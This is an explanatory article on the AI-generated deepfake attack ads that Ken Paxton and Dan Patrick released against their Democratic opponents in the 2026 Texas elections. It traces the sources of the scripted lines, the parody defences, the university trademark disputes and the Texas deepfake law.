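# The AI-generated attack ads of Ken Paxton and Dan Patrick in the 2026 Texas elections

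## The candidates, the races and how AI campaign video is made

In September 2026, less than two months before the Texas general election, two Republican candidates released attack ads with AI-generated likenesses of their Democratic opponents. A likeness is a person's recognisable face, body or voice. Ken Paxton, the nominee for the U.S. Senate, ran an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico talks about religion and gender identity. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, posted two ads on X with AI-generated video of his challenger, Vikki Goodwin. Goodwin filed a criminal complaint on September 19 under a 2019 Texas law on deepfake videos, and her spokeswoman said the posts disappeared the next day (Leggio, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*, 2026). Paxton and Patrick both lost in the general election on November 3.

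Both campaigns used generative AI, software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a description or samples. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated that campaigns spent over $137 million on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads in the 2026 midterm cycle, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to Shuham in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). Shuham described Republicans as embracing such ads and Democrats as mostly avoiding them.

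### The candidates and their offices

Paxton had been Texas attorney general since 2015. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached him in 2023 on corruption charges, and the state Senate acquitted him. To reach the November ballot, he had to beat the incumbent Republican senator, John Cornyn, who had been in office for more than two decades. Neither man won a majority in the March primary, so they went to a runoff on May 26. President Trump endorsed Paxton the week before, and Paxton won about 64% of the vote, according to KERA News' *Texas runoff results* (2026). Republican leaders had warned that the party could lose the seat if it nominated Paxton. The general election became the most expensive Senate race in the country, as Cobler reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026).

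Talarico, who was 37, had taught in public schools before he entered the Texas House in 2019 as a representative from the Austin area. He was on leave from Austin Presbyterian Theological Seminary, where he had been training to become a pastor in the Presbyterian Church (USA). He became the first Democrat to win a U.S. Senate election in Texas since 1988.

The second race was for lieutenant governor, an office with no close equivalent in most other states. The lieutenant governor presides over the state Senate and helps set the legislature's agenda, and most of the job's power comes from rules that senators adopt at the start of each session. Patrick had held the post since 2015 and used it to push the Senate steadily to the right. After the May runoff he had more than $30 million in his campaign account. Goodwin, a real estate broker who had flipped a Texas House seat in 2018, had reported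 $145,994 a week before she beat the union leader Marcos Vélez in that runoff, according to The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organisation in Austin.

Patrick rarely attacked or even named an opponent in his three earlier runs for lieutenant governor. By late summer he was attacking Goodwin by name, and she led him in one October poll, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Vikki Goodwin Unseats Dan Patrick to Become Texas Lieutenant Governor* (2026). His AI ads therefore come from the part of the campaign when he had begun to treat her as a threat. She became the state's first Democratic lieutenant governor in 27 years.

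Gina Hinojosa, a state representative from Austin, was above Goodwin on the state ticket. She won the nomination for governor in March and faced the incumbent, Greg Abbott, who had a $95.5 million campaign fund, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on primary night. Hinojosa won too, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). All three Democrats at the top of the ticket came from the Texas House and from in or around Austin, the state's liberal capital. That made it easy for Republicans to campaign against them as a group, and Abbott was already tying Talarico's views to other Democratic candidates in March.

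| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Primaries: Talarico and Hinojosa win their nominations; Paxton and Cornyn go to a runoff, as do Goodwin and Vélez |
| May 26 | Runoffs: Paxton beats Cornyn, and Goodwin beats Vélez |
| September 7 | Labor Day, the customary start of the autumn campaign |
| September 19 | Goodwin files her complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office |
| October 4 | Thirty days remain before election day |
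| October 19 | In-person early voting begins |
| November 3 | Election day |

Paxton's AI-generated version of Talarico had become national news by September 9. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' worry that such ads would lead voters to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. The timing of Goodwin's complaint matters because the Texas law applies within 30 days of an election. She filed on September 19, exactly 30 days before the start of early voting, while the 30-day mark before election day is October 4.

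### Talarico's faith as a line of attack

The theme of Paxton's ad was already old by September. Talarico had built his political career on using the Bible to explain progressive positions in floor speeches, sermons and podcasts, and recordings of nearly all of them were online. Republicans began circulating the most quotable clips as soon as he won his primary.

The attacks on Talarico relied mostly on three remarks he made in 2021. The best known is "God is nonbinary", which he said on the House floor while opposing a bill that required school athletes to play on teams matching their biological sex. Citing Genesis, he added that God is "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between". He also said that transgender children are made in God's image. In a committee debate on similar legislation, he said that modern science recognises six biological sexes. He was asking the bill's author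 how it would treat intersex children, who are born without typical sex traits, and he then listed the chromosomal variations he had in mind. In March, The Texas Tribune (2026) described the context of both remarks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the third surfaced only in June, when the research arm of the Republican National Committee shared audio of a podcast on which Talarico had called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity".

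Paxton took up the theme on the night he won the runoff, calling Talarico "a vegan who thinks God is nonbinary". Talarico had denied being vegan, and PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found no public evidence that he was. Through the summer Paxton regularly raised Talarico's faith in his speeches. On Patrick's podcast he described Talarico's views as "antithetical to historical Christian views", and at times he said outright that Talarico could not be considered a Christian, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

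This could work in Texas in large part because of the state's mix of denominations. About 67% of adults there are Christian, but roughly 27% are evangelical and only 10% are mainline Protestants, like Talarico, according to Pew Research Center figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate hopeful Talarico touts his faith*. Evangelicals hold that salvation comes only through Jesus and that the literal text of the Bible is without error. Mainline Protestants are more willing to see their faith as one among several and to adapt it to the people it serves. A sentence that is taken as a theological provocation in a mainline seminary can sound like blasphemy in an evangelical church, and a Republican legislator and Baptist deacon used the word "blasphemous" to the Inquirer.

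Talarico called some of his old comments "cringy" but defended their substance, saying he had meant that God cannot be put into human categories. He also attacked Paxton in turn. Paxton supported a state law that requires classrooms to display donated copies of the Ten Commandments, and defended it in court. Talarico had called the bill "idolatrous" in a 2023 speech that drew more than 5.7 million views on X. Paxton had his own troubles with religious voters because his wife, the state senator Angela Paxton, had filed for divorce "on biblical grounds" in July 2025. Even so, in a Fox News poll that the Tribune cited, 78% of white evangelicals preferred him, while 51% of all registered voters preferred Talarico.

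So by Labor Day, Paxton's campaign had a tested theme and a stock of genuine quotations. It also had hours of clear video of the man who said them, which the software needs.

### Making a synthetic candidate

To make an AI campaign video, a producer first collects photographs and footage that show the person's face from several angles, along with recordings of the voice. This can be hard for a private citizen, but it takes an afternoon for a politician because debates, floor speeches and interviews are public. Current voice-cloning systems can work from less than a minute of audio.

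The next step is the script. A person usually decides what goes into it, even when software helps draft it. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republican senators, published the script of an ad in which an AI-generated likeness of Talarico reads out his old social media posts. The script has lines for two narrators and for the likeness, which also makes remarks between the posts, such as "Oh and best for last!" Whether a synthetic candidate misquotes the real one depends almost entirely on the script, because the software voices invented sentences as fluently as verbatim quotations.

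The producer then uses two kinds of generator. A speech model reduces the voice sample to a numerical description of its pitch, timbre and accent, and produces audio of the script in that voice. A video model typically starts from frames of random noise and refines them in many small steps until they fit both a written description of the scene and the reference pictures of the face. Some systems produce picture and sound together. Others make the picture first, then adjust the lips to match the audio. A producer can also start from real footage and replace only the mouth and the voice, keeping the original room, clothes and gestures.

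Generated clips tend to be short, and some have errors, such as a hand that changes shape or a face that stops matching the original. An editor discards those clips, joins the rest, and adds music, captions, narration, the sponsor's statement and any notice about AI. In Paxton's ad, a narrator calls Talarico "wrong for Texas" and Paxton then appears to say that he approved the message, according to The Advocate.

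A film crew with an actor and a make-up department could have produced any of these videos, but at greater cost. An expert told PolitiFact that falsehoods of this sort once required a full movie studio, and that few candidates would have gone to that trouble for something viewers could still easily recognise as fake.

### Deepfakes, cartoons and cut clips

A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that realistically depicts a real person doing or saying something they did not. Paxton's ad fits this definition. The Advocate found that it took fragments of Talarico's real remarks, changed some of the wording, and put them into a scripted speech he never gave. A viewer who remembers one of the real lines cannot tell from the footage where it ends and the campaign's writing begins.

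Other AI ads are plainly unrealistic. In June the conservative group Citizens for Sanity released a video of Talarico in front of a border fence, sweeping the ground and rolling out a mat that reads "Everybody is welcome" while men with tattoos and guns cheer. Like a political cartoon, the video exaggerates a position its target is supposed to hold. Hardly anyone would take it for news footage, but a viewer can still come away with a false idea of that position.

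The third technique, cutting real recordings short, needs no AI. In a January primary debate, Talarico compared the southern border to a front porch, which ought to have "a giant welcome mat" but also a lock on its door. PolitiFact showed that a pro-Paxton ad used the real recording but stopped it before he mentioned the lock. Another ad had Talarico saying "I love the trans children". According to the Dallas Observer, he said those words on a podcast in 2023, when asked to name something he loved besides family and friends, and the sentence went on to specify the children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to speak up for themselves.

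The border remark appears in both the cartoon and the cut clip. The cut clip is probably more misleading because every frame of it is authentic, but it is also easier to correct because a reporter can play the missing half from the full recording. A deepfaked speech has no full recording, so a fact-checker has to track down each sentence separately, as Gore did in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity* (2026).

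Patrick's campaign presented its ads as cartoons rather than realistic fakes, though the line between the two is a matter of judgement. His spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called them "an obvious parody produced to entertain". A parody imitates its subject and exaggerates for comic or critical effect. The parody defence is the argument that no reasonable viewer would take the material as fact, so it deceives nobody. It depends on what viewers understand, not on which software made the picture. That matters in Texas because the state's legal term, "deep fake video", covers only video made with intent to deceive.

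The usual proposal for removing the doubt is a disclosure label, a notice in or beside an ad that it contains AI-generated or altered material. Talarico's campaign did the reverse and labeled one of its own ads "Made by humans, not AI". Either label shows how the footage was made, but not who wrote the words. The same AI notice could appear on an ad in which Talarico's likeness reads his actual posts and on one in which it reads sentences a campaign wrote for him.

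## Paxton's ad: an AI-generated Talarico reads invented Bible passages

Paxton's campaign titled its ad "King James", a pun on the 1611 King James Bible and James Talarico's name. In the video, a realistic AI-generated Talarico rewrites scripture and reads the result aloud. *‘Twisted’* (Kovacs, 2026), published by the conservative site WorldNetDaily, describes the main visual joke, in which the King James Bible becomes the "King James Talarico Bible".

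### The script and the release

Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026) reproduces most of the script, which begins with an imitation of Genesis: "In the beginning, God was nonbinary, and he wasn't a Christian." In the next sentence, modeled on "Let there be light", God says "Let there be six genders", and there were. The AI-generated Talarico then adapts John 3:16, in which God so loved the world that he gave his only Son, by adding that the Son "was a radical feminist and never asked people to worship Him".

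The likeness then switches from the biblical style to a conversational one, as if in an interview, and says, "Look, I always think of myself as a Christian who hates Christianity." A narrator says, "James Talarico, wrong for Texas." The likeness says that "America is not a Christian nation", and the narrator adds, "And wrong for America too." The ad ends with Paxton's approval message.

These lines total about 75 words, 65 of them spoken by the likeness. With Paxton's statement, they would take roughly half a minute to say, the usual length of a television ad.

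The first reports on the ad appeared on Tuesday, September 8. The San Antonio Current, an alternative newspaper, reported that the campaign timed the release to coincide with the Republican Midterm Convention in Dallas. National parties normally hold conventions only in presidential election years, so the event gave Paxton an unusual chance to reach party activists and national reporters in his own state. He had reason to want their attention, because he trailed in two of the three recent polls listed in The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026). Talarico led those two by five points and three points, and Paxton led the third by one point.

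Reports differ on how the ad reached voters. The Current credited its still image to Paxton's X account, and The Advocate embedded a copy from YouTube. Neither mentioned a television station or an airtime purchase. Gore, writing for FactCheck.org on September 15, said that Paxton "is running" the ad, which could describe either a paid television spot or an online video. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* opens by describing AI-generated ads in general as "flooding the airwaves and social media", but Axios reported only that Paxton had "released" his ad.

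The ad's format suggests television. Federal law requires candidates to state their approval, on screen or in a voice-over, in their own television ads but not in social media videos. Campaigns often record the statement anyway so that they can use the same file everywhere. Paxton's campaign probably made an ad that could run on television and launched it online. Whether it later bought airtime is unconfirmed.

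It is also unclear whether the ad had an AI disclosure label. The Advocate, the Current and Axios all reported that the footage was AI-generated, but none mentioned a label in the video. *Paxton Points to Talarico's Own Claims about God, Jesus* (Giatti, 2026), published in The Christian Post, reported that the ad named the Ken Paxton for Senate campaign as having paid for it.

### Where the lines come from

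Talarico made several of these remarks in 2021, during his second term as a state representative. The ad combines remarks from legislative debate, sermon and podcast conversation, making them sound like one statement of belief.

| Line in the ad | Closest real remark | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| "God was nonbinary" | "God is nonbinary" | Texas House floor, 2021 |
| "he wasn't a Christian" | "God is not a Christian" | A sermon |
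| "Let there be six genders" | "many more than two biological sexes", of which "there are six" | House Public Education Committee, April 2021 |
| "a radical feminist" | Jesus as a "feminist" | A sermon |
| "never asked people to worship Him" | Attributed to Talarico by supporters of the ad, without a date | Not identified |
| "a Christian who hates Christianity" | The same words | *Activist Theology* podcast, March 2021 |
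| "America is not a Christian nation" | Attributed to Talarico by supporters of the ad, without a date | Consistent with his stand against Christian nationalism |

Of the seven lines, the podcast line is the closest to what Talarico said. He was a guest of Roberto Che Henderson-Espinoza, a theologian who had taught at Duke Divinity School, according to The Washington Times. He was talking about institutional religion, The Dallas Express (2026) reported. He also said he had stayed a Christian because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical and revolutionary than any political or economic philosophy. The Advocate, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes, noted that Paxton's ad omits this explanation. Without it, a listener can reasonably wonder why Talarico calls himself a Christian, when the remark was a believer's complaint about the church.

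At an earlier rally in North Texas, Paxton quoted Talarico as saying "I'm a Christian, but I hate Christianity", then asked the audience how many Christians they knew who had said that, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The AI ad's wording is closer to Talarico's original podcast remark than Paxton's was. The ad also shows an AI-generated Talarico saying the line, which Republicans had previously circulated as an audio recording.

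The campaign changed one verb in Talarico's remark to get "God was nonbinary" and, more importantly, removed the context. Talarico made the remark in a speech against a bill on school sports. According to The Texas Tribune, he was criticizing Republican colleagues who, in his view, twisted Bible passages to "justify hurting children", which he called "a special kind of sin". Blaze Media quoted a longer passage in which he went on to call transgender children perfect, beautiful and sacred. The ad leaves out the bill, his colleagues and the children.

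Talarico's point about God is also more conventional than his wording. Christian theology has long held that God has no body and no sex, and the Catholic catechism teaches that God is neither man nor woman. "Nonbinary" is a recent word for people whose gender identity is neither exclusively male nor exclusively female, and he took a side in a current political argument by applying it to God. He told CBS that he was being "intentionally provocative". In a statement to the Tribune in February, he defended the idea by citing Paul's letter to the Galatians, which says that in Christ "there is neither male nor female".

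Two lines in the ad come from sermons. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, reported on the sermon in which Talarico said that God is not a Christian. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, had already used that sentence as the title of a 2011 book, meaning that God does not belong to a single religion. The ad puts it in the middle of the creation story, where it mainly sounds like a denial of the faith.

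Patheos' *The Gospel According to Talarico*, a hostile critique of Talarico's theology, describes a sermon in which he calls Jesus a feminist and cites the Gospel of Thomas, an early collection of sayings attributed to Jesus that is not part of the Bible. The source of "radical" is less clear. In an earlier AI ad by Citizens for Sanity, which PolitiFact examined, a synthetic Talarico said "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist." The real Talarico may have used both words together somewhere. If he did not, Paxton's ad borrowed the phrase from the earlier ad and again presented it to voters as his own words.

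"America is not a Christian nation" fits Talarico's open opposition to Christian nationalism, the view that the United States is by nature a Christian country and that its laws should reflect this. As an argument about government, the sentence refers to the Constitution, which bars Congress from establishing a religion, and many devout Americans would agree with it. The narrator's reply, "And wrong for America too", works only if the viewer hears the sentence as an insult to the country or to Christians.

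### How six sexes became six genders

The line about six genders went through more changes than any other, and most of them happened before Paxton's campaign wrote its script.

Talarico said in committee that there were six biological sexes, while asking Republican representative Cole Hefner how Hefner's school sports bill would treat intersex children. He said the number had surprised him too. He listed chromosomal variations and concluded from them that sex is a spectrum and "oftentimes it can be very ambiguous".

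Talarico's argument is disputable, because many biologists would describe those variations as conditions that occur within two sexes rather than as four more sexes. But he was talking about bodies and chromosomes, and he made the argument to find out how a law would treat a small group of children.

After Talarico won his primary in March 2026, Republicans took up his reference to six sexes. Brandon Gill, a Texas congressman, said he could not wait to hear Talarico explain "the other four" to voters. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, replaced "sexes" with "genders," asking, "Which of the six genders is Talarico?" President Trump made the same substitution, according to The Advocate. Sex usually refers to physical traits such as chromosomes and reproductive organs, and gender to social roles or a person's own sense of identity. The substitution therefore turns a claim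 about rare conditions at birth into one about how many identities people may choose from.

A Paxton commercial made from real recordings then used the remark. The Dallas Observer compared it with the full exchange and found that the campaign stopped the clip right after "there are six". That cut out the surprise, the list and the mention of intersex children, but viewers still heard the noun Talarico had used.

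The AI ad removed that last constraint, because its writers could put Miller's word in Talarico's voice. In committee Talarico appealed to science and presented the number as something he had recently learned, but in the ad he reads it from a Bible as a command of God: "Let there be six genders". Someone who looks up the 2021 hearing will find the number six and may conclude that the ad was broadly right, though Talarico was not talking about gender there and did not say that God had created six of anything.

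### Whose words they are

Supporters of the ad said that it simply quotes Talarico. Pat Gray, who hosts a show on BlazeTV, predicted that Democrats would complain about the AI. He told his audience, "Those are all things that James Talarico has actually said," then added, "Just not right after each other." Blaze Media's article about the show has the phrase "James Talarico's own words" in its headline but calls the speech "a fictional monologue".

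Gray's claim is true of the podcast remark and nearly true of the line about a nonbinary God, but not of the line about six genders. He also understated the significance of his concession about the order of the lines. When a campaign edits real clips together, the rooms, clothes and camera angles change, so viewers can see that somebody chose the pieces. The Dallas Observer counted six such clips in Paxton's earlier commercial. The AI version has no visible cuts, so remarks that Talarico made to a committee, a congregation and a podcast host appear as a single reading.

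JT Ennis, a spokesman for Talarico, told the Current that Paxton and his "billionaire backers" were using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth because they can't rely on facts". His criticism is accurate for the mock scripture but too strong for the ad as a whole, because Talarico did call himself a Christian who hates Christianity.

The fact-checkers took positions between the two. Gore gave the mildest summary, writing for FactCheck.org that the AI-generated Talarico repeats several statements the real one made about religion and gender identity, but some without their context. Axios also found that the ad drew on real remarks, and added that it altered some of the wording. The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, emphasized the fabrication and called the video a performance that Talarico "never gave".

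These accounts hardly disagree on the facts. Much of the script nearly quotes Talarico but leaves out his explanations, a common fault in attack ads that a campaign can commit just by trimming real quotes. As a record of an event, though, the whole video is false, because Talarico never sat down with a rewritten Bible and said this. Gore's approach suits a voter who wants to know what Talarico believes. It works less well for "six genders", where restoring the context is not enough because the campaign changed the claim itself.

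Paxton's campaign could have defended the first half of the ad as parody, since hardly anybody will believe that Talarico has published his own Bible. That defence is weaker for the second half, where the AI-generated Talarico stops reading and says "Look" as if explaining himself. A viewer who laughed at the mock Genesis gets no signal that the conversational lines are also scripted. Gray's defence is also hard to combine with a parody defence, because he wanted the audience to accept the lines as Talarico's real opinions, while a parody defence depends on nobody taking them as fact.

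The dispute remained more about fairness than law, partly because the ad came out nearly four weeks before the state's 30-day window opened.

### What the campaigns, commentators and clergy said

When The Advocate asked, Paxton's campaign did not explain why it had manufactured footage instead of using authentic video of Talarico's words in context. The campaign had plenty of authentic video. On May 28, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Talarico Distances Himself From ‘Cringey’ Comments Ahead of Midterms* on a new Paxton ad that showed Talarico speaking of "six biological sexes".

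Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Axios that Paxton would probably have been "better served just letting the quotes speak for themselves", because distrust of AI is one of the few things the left and the right share. By using AI, he risked shifting the argument from Talarico's views to his own methods.

The weakness in Kreps's advice is that Paxton had already followed it. His campaign had spent the summer on the genuine quotations, and by September he was still behind in two of the three polls that The Advocate listed. A fourth month of the same clips probably would not have made news, whereas conservative and liberal outlets covered the AI ad within days. But Kreps was right about the subject of the coverage. The Advocate called the attack "literally fake" in its headline, and the Current opened its report by describing politicians who could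 not make "dirt stick" and had turned to "phony footage".

The ad got a friendlier reception in the conservative Christian press. Giatti's headline in The Christian Post presented it as Paxton pointing to "Talarico's Own Claims", and the article said the ad accused Talarico of weaponising the Christian faith for political purposes. Neither the headline nor that summary mentions AI. Readers of The Christian Post could therefore think the half-minute video quotes Talarico, while readers of The Advocate could think it is a forgery.

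Clergy had been arguing over Talarico's own remarks for months before the ad. In March Josh Howerton, pastor of the Dallas megachurch Lakepointe Church, said that progressivism would hollow out a religion and "wear it like a skin suit", and that Talarico was doing this. In June a group of pastors published an open letter to Talarico, and The Washington Times (2026) printed parts of it. The pastors quoted Genesis, "Male and female He created them", against his statements on biological sex and accused him of reshaping Christianity to suit his culture's values.

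The pastors' letter made a severe case against Talarico without changing what he had said. He had drawn on Genesis in his House speech, and they answered him from the same book, so a reader of both could decide which interpretation was better. Paxton's ad imitates the style of Genesis, but the campaign wrote the interpretation that the ad mocks, so viewers have no argument of Talarico's to judge.

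Randall Balmer, a historian of American religion and an Episcopal priest, defended Talarico in an August column and accused Paxton of misusing scripture himself. Balmer (2026) wrote that few self-described evangelicals could match Paxton for "selective literalism", the habit of insisting on the exact text of some passages and ignoring others. He also suggested that a candidate facing a seminarian might prefer to talk about fuel prices.

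Talarico's answers changed along with the attacks. In an interview with The New York Times after the March primary, he stood by the principles behind the remarks, including that transgender people deserve dignity, but said he "probably would have said them differently". On May 27, the day after Paxton won the runoff, he told CBS that he regretted some statements and had "missed the mark" in others, but that Paxton was "intentionally clipping my cringey comments" to distract from a career of corruption. In August he still said Paxton had taken his statements out of context, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

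All of those replies accept that the words were Talarico's. They were awkward to give because a candidate who asks for context has to repeat the quotation and then explain it, and explaining a remark about chromosomes or the nature of God takes longer than making it. After the AI ad, his campaign had a shorter answer, which Ennis gave when he said that Paxton had put words in Talarico's mouth. This let Talarico talk about the forgery without discussing the theology.

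Talarico was using that answer himself by the start of October. In a clip that Raw America (2026), a left-leaning account, shared on October 2, he criticised Paxton for using his image in AI-generated campaign videos and said he did not need AI "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". His first negative television ad had covered the same subject. The Texas Tribune (2026) described it as a 30-second spot on the corruption allegations against Paxton.

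## Patrick's ads: AI-generated Democrats at college football games

Patrick released his football ad on Saturday, September 5, three days before the first reports on Paxton's ad. Most college teams opened their season that weekend. Priest (2026) reported in *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad* that the ad was 50 seconds long and that Patrick posted it on X with a caption about "the failed playbook Goodwin and her socialist squad have for Texas". "The Squad" is also the nickname of a group of left-wing Democrats in the U.S. House, so the caption linked three state politicians to national figures Republicans often campaign against.

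The ad shows AI-generated likenesses of Goodwin, Hinojosa and Talarico, each at a different public university, spoiling something football fans enjoy. Only Goodwin was running against Patrick.

### Taxes, finger guns and tofu

Goodwin's scene is at a University of Texas Longhorns game. Her likeness writes down ideas for new taxes, which the San Antonio Current listed as a soda tax, a brisket tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge". When the crowd chants "Texas", she says, "They should be chanting taxes instead!" Her shirt also has "taxes" printed in place of "Texas", according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*.

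The Current did not trace any of these taxes to a bill or speech of Goodwin's, and she called the statements fabricated. The scene seems to rest on the general Republican charge that Democrats raise taxes. A tax on happiness would be impossible to collect, but some of the others are less absurd. Philadelphia and Seattle tax sweetened drinks, so a Democrat could plausibly propose a soda tax. Texas already charges sales tax on soft drinks and on brisket served in restaurants.

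Hinojosa's likeness appears at Texas Tech, in Lubbock, where fans salute their team by raising a thumb and pointing a forefinger like a pistol. She demands a permit for the finger guns. The joke probably alludes to a law Abbott signed in 2021 that lets most adults over 21 carry a handgun without a license. Most Democrats in the Texas House voted against it. Of the three scenes, this one is the most like an ordinary political cartoon, because it exaggerates a position that many Democrats hold.

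The last scene is set at Texas A&M, where Talarico's likeness eats tofu and asks why the "12th Man" has to be so gendered. A&M students call themselves the 12th Man because a football team has eleven players on the field, and in 1922 a student named E. King Gill came down from the stands and put on a uniform in case injuries left his team short of players. Students still stand through games to show they are ready to play.

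The tofu joke repeats Paxton's claim that Talarico is a vegan, which Talarico had denied. The second joke has a better basis, since he had spoken and written about gender for years. In March the NRSC built an AI ad partly on his old posts, which the committee called "extreme statements praising transgenderism", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). But the Current cited no remark by him about the 12th Man, and the campaign appears to have invented the question in the ad.

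### The second ad and the question of a label

Much less is known about Patrick's other ad. Leggio reported that the campaign had released two ads with AI-generated video of Goodwin, but described neither. Freemon and Dial (2026), in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick*, a report for the Dallas television station Fox 4, also counted two. Walker wrote of "ads", in the plural, that showed Goodwin at a football game in the "taxes" shirt. The second ad may have been another football clip, perhaps a shorter cut of her scene, since campaigns often make several versions of a video for social media. It may also have been about something else.

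The second ad's release date is also unconfirmed. The football ad stayed on Patrick's X account for about two weeks, until both ads disappeared on September 20. The Current reported that he had posted it on his social media accounts. Its length suggests that the campaign made it for the internet, because television stations usually sell political ads in 30- or 60-second slots.

The football ad probably had no AI disclosure label. Neither the Current nor Walker mentioned one, but the stronger evidence is that Priest, writing nine days after the release, said only that the ad "appears to be" AI-generated. She would hardly have needed that caution if the campaign had put a clear notice in the video. Texas law did not require a label. The Dallas Observer reported that a bill to require one passed the House but never reached a committee in the Senate, over which Patrick presides.

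Patrick's campaign later argued that everyone could see the ads were a joke. A label identifying them as an AI parody would have made that argument much easier.

### The universities' names and symbols

The first formal objections were about the ads' use of football brands. All three universities limit how outsiders may use their names and symbols, including in political campaigns. Goodwin told the Current on September 9 that Democratic colleagues had contacted the University of Texas at Austin to point out that Patrick had used its brand without written consent.

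Terry Canales, a Democratic state representative from Edinburg, asked the presidents of all three schools whether they had authorized the use and, if not, what they would do about it. His chief of staff, Alma Uribe, told Priest that Canales wanted the presidents to seek the ad's removal if they had not authorized the use. Someone at Texas A&M promptly replied that officials would look into it. The University of Texas and Texas Tech had not replied by the afternoon of Friday, September 11.

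Priest repeatedly asked the universities whether Patrick had permission to use their symbols, whether their employees or resources had helped make the ad, and whether they would ask him to take it down. None of them answered, and Patrick's campaign did not respond to her questions about permission. The universities could have complained if Patrick had used the symbols without asking, but they would have had to explain any help they had agreed to give him, because Texas law bars them from using public resources to support a candidate.

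Andrew Cates, a Texas campaign and election lawyer, told Priest that he would be surprised if the universities asked Patrick to remove the ad, because "they have a lot to lose politically and financially". Patrick had great influence over their state funding and had repeatedly threatened it while pressing them to drop policies he considered "woke". He also had a personal tie to the Texas Tech system, whose chancellor, Brandon Creighton, had left the state Senate, where Patrick presides, to take the job in 2025.

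Texas A&M usually challenges unauthorized use of its trademarks. It sued the Seattle Seahawks in 2006 and the Indianapolis Colts in 2015 over the phrase "12th Man", which it owns as a trademark. Both cases ended in settlements.

A lawsuit against Patrick would have been harder to win. A trademark owner generally has to show that someone else's use of the mark is likely to confuse the public about who made or sponsored something. MasterCard sued Ralph Nader over a 2000 presidential campaign ad that imitated its "Priceless" commercials, and a federal judge ruled for Nader in 2004. Like Nader, Patrick could have argued that his ad was political speech. But his ad treated the universities' traditions fondly and showed Democrats ruining them, so viewers could more easily have supposed that the schools approved than if it had made fun of them. The question became much less urgent once the ads disappeared.

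### The case for parody

Goodwin first criticized the ads publicly on political grounds. She told the Current that the fake images and fabricated statements showed that Patrick's campaign was desperate, and that her own platform was popular enough that "I don't really need to lie". She said she didn't need negative AI ads because there was already plenty of information about Patrick. The Current reported in the same article that no laws regulated AI in political ads, but it overlooked the 2019 law that Goodwin invoked ten days later.

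She also said that the ads made it hard for viewers to separate fact from fiction. In support, The Current cited a survey by iProov in which fewer than 0.1% of respondents reliably identified the deepfakes they saw. iProov sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The survey is also a poor guide to this ad because it tested whether people could recognise synthetic images, while Patrick's viewers could doubt from the content alone that Goodwin had proposed a tax on happiness.

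The survey's more relevant finding is that 39% of respondents aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. Viewers who do not know that software can produce such footage may assume that Goodwin really was in the stadium, even if they recognise that the lines are jokes.

Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, who had called the material an obvious parody, told The New York Times after Goodwin filed her complaint that "no reasonable person could view it any other way." He also said the campaign had not published any of the parodies within 30 days of the election. That second point would hold even if the videos had fooled viewers.

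Blakemore was largely right about the jokes, since a reasonable viewer would not take permits for finger guns or a surcharge on nostalgia as real policy. But his claim that the campaign made the ads "to entertain" is hard to reconcile with Patrick's caption, which told people that this was the playbook the Democrats *had* for Texas. The ads used comic exaggeration to make a serious charge, that these three Democrats would tax and regulate ordinary pleasures. Political cartoons work the same way, and people don't think less of them for it. Still, the campaign was asking for the freedom of a comedian while trying to persuade voters.

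The Current also accused Patrick of inconsistency, because in 2024 he had directed the legislature to address deepfakes that simulate child pornography. This objection is weak, since a politician can want to ban sexual images of children and still think campaigns should be free to mock their opponents. The harder question for Patrick was why he thought his own ads needed no notice.

### Invented policies and altered quotations

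Patrick's football ad strays further than Paxton's from what the candidates really said. Paxton's writers copied one of Talarico's remarks word for word and stayed close to several others. The Advocate said the result turned his "real support for LGBTQ+ equality into a fictional sermon". Goodwin's lines in the football ad have no known source. Vinny Minchillo, a Republican ad maker interviewed in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026), uses AI for small things such as transitions between shots, but cautioned that when you "create something out of whole cloth, you just have to be smart".

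Paxton's ad is still more likely than Patrick's to leave a voter with a false belief. Its accurate lines make the altered ones more believable, whereas a voter who searches for Goodwin's brisket tax won't find one. The two ads are also staged differently. Walker cited Paxton's as an example of a "hyperrealistic" ad and contrasted it with more cartoonish ads that candidates have defended as parody.

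Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, reported a similar distinction between two earlier AI ads about Talarico. Sandra Cai, who founded the deepfake-detection company Plurall AI, thought the absurd one would fool few voters, while the realistic one from the NRSC could influence even savvy viewers. Cai has a product to sell and was giving an opinion, not test results, but her reasoning fits the Texas ads well.

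Viewers can't always tell when a statement is invented, however. In August Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video in which an AI-generated Rebecca Cooke, his Democratic opponent, says that she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to every "illegal alien". Walker reported that Cooke never said it. A viewer may dismiss the first part, since no candidate would confess to it, but still believe the healthcare promise, because it sounds like a position that some Democrats hold. In Patrick's ad, the soda tax comes closest to this, because it is an ordinary proposal among ridiculous ones.

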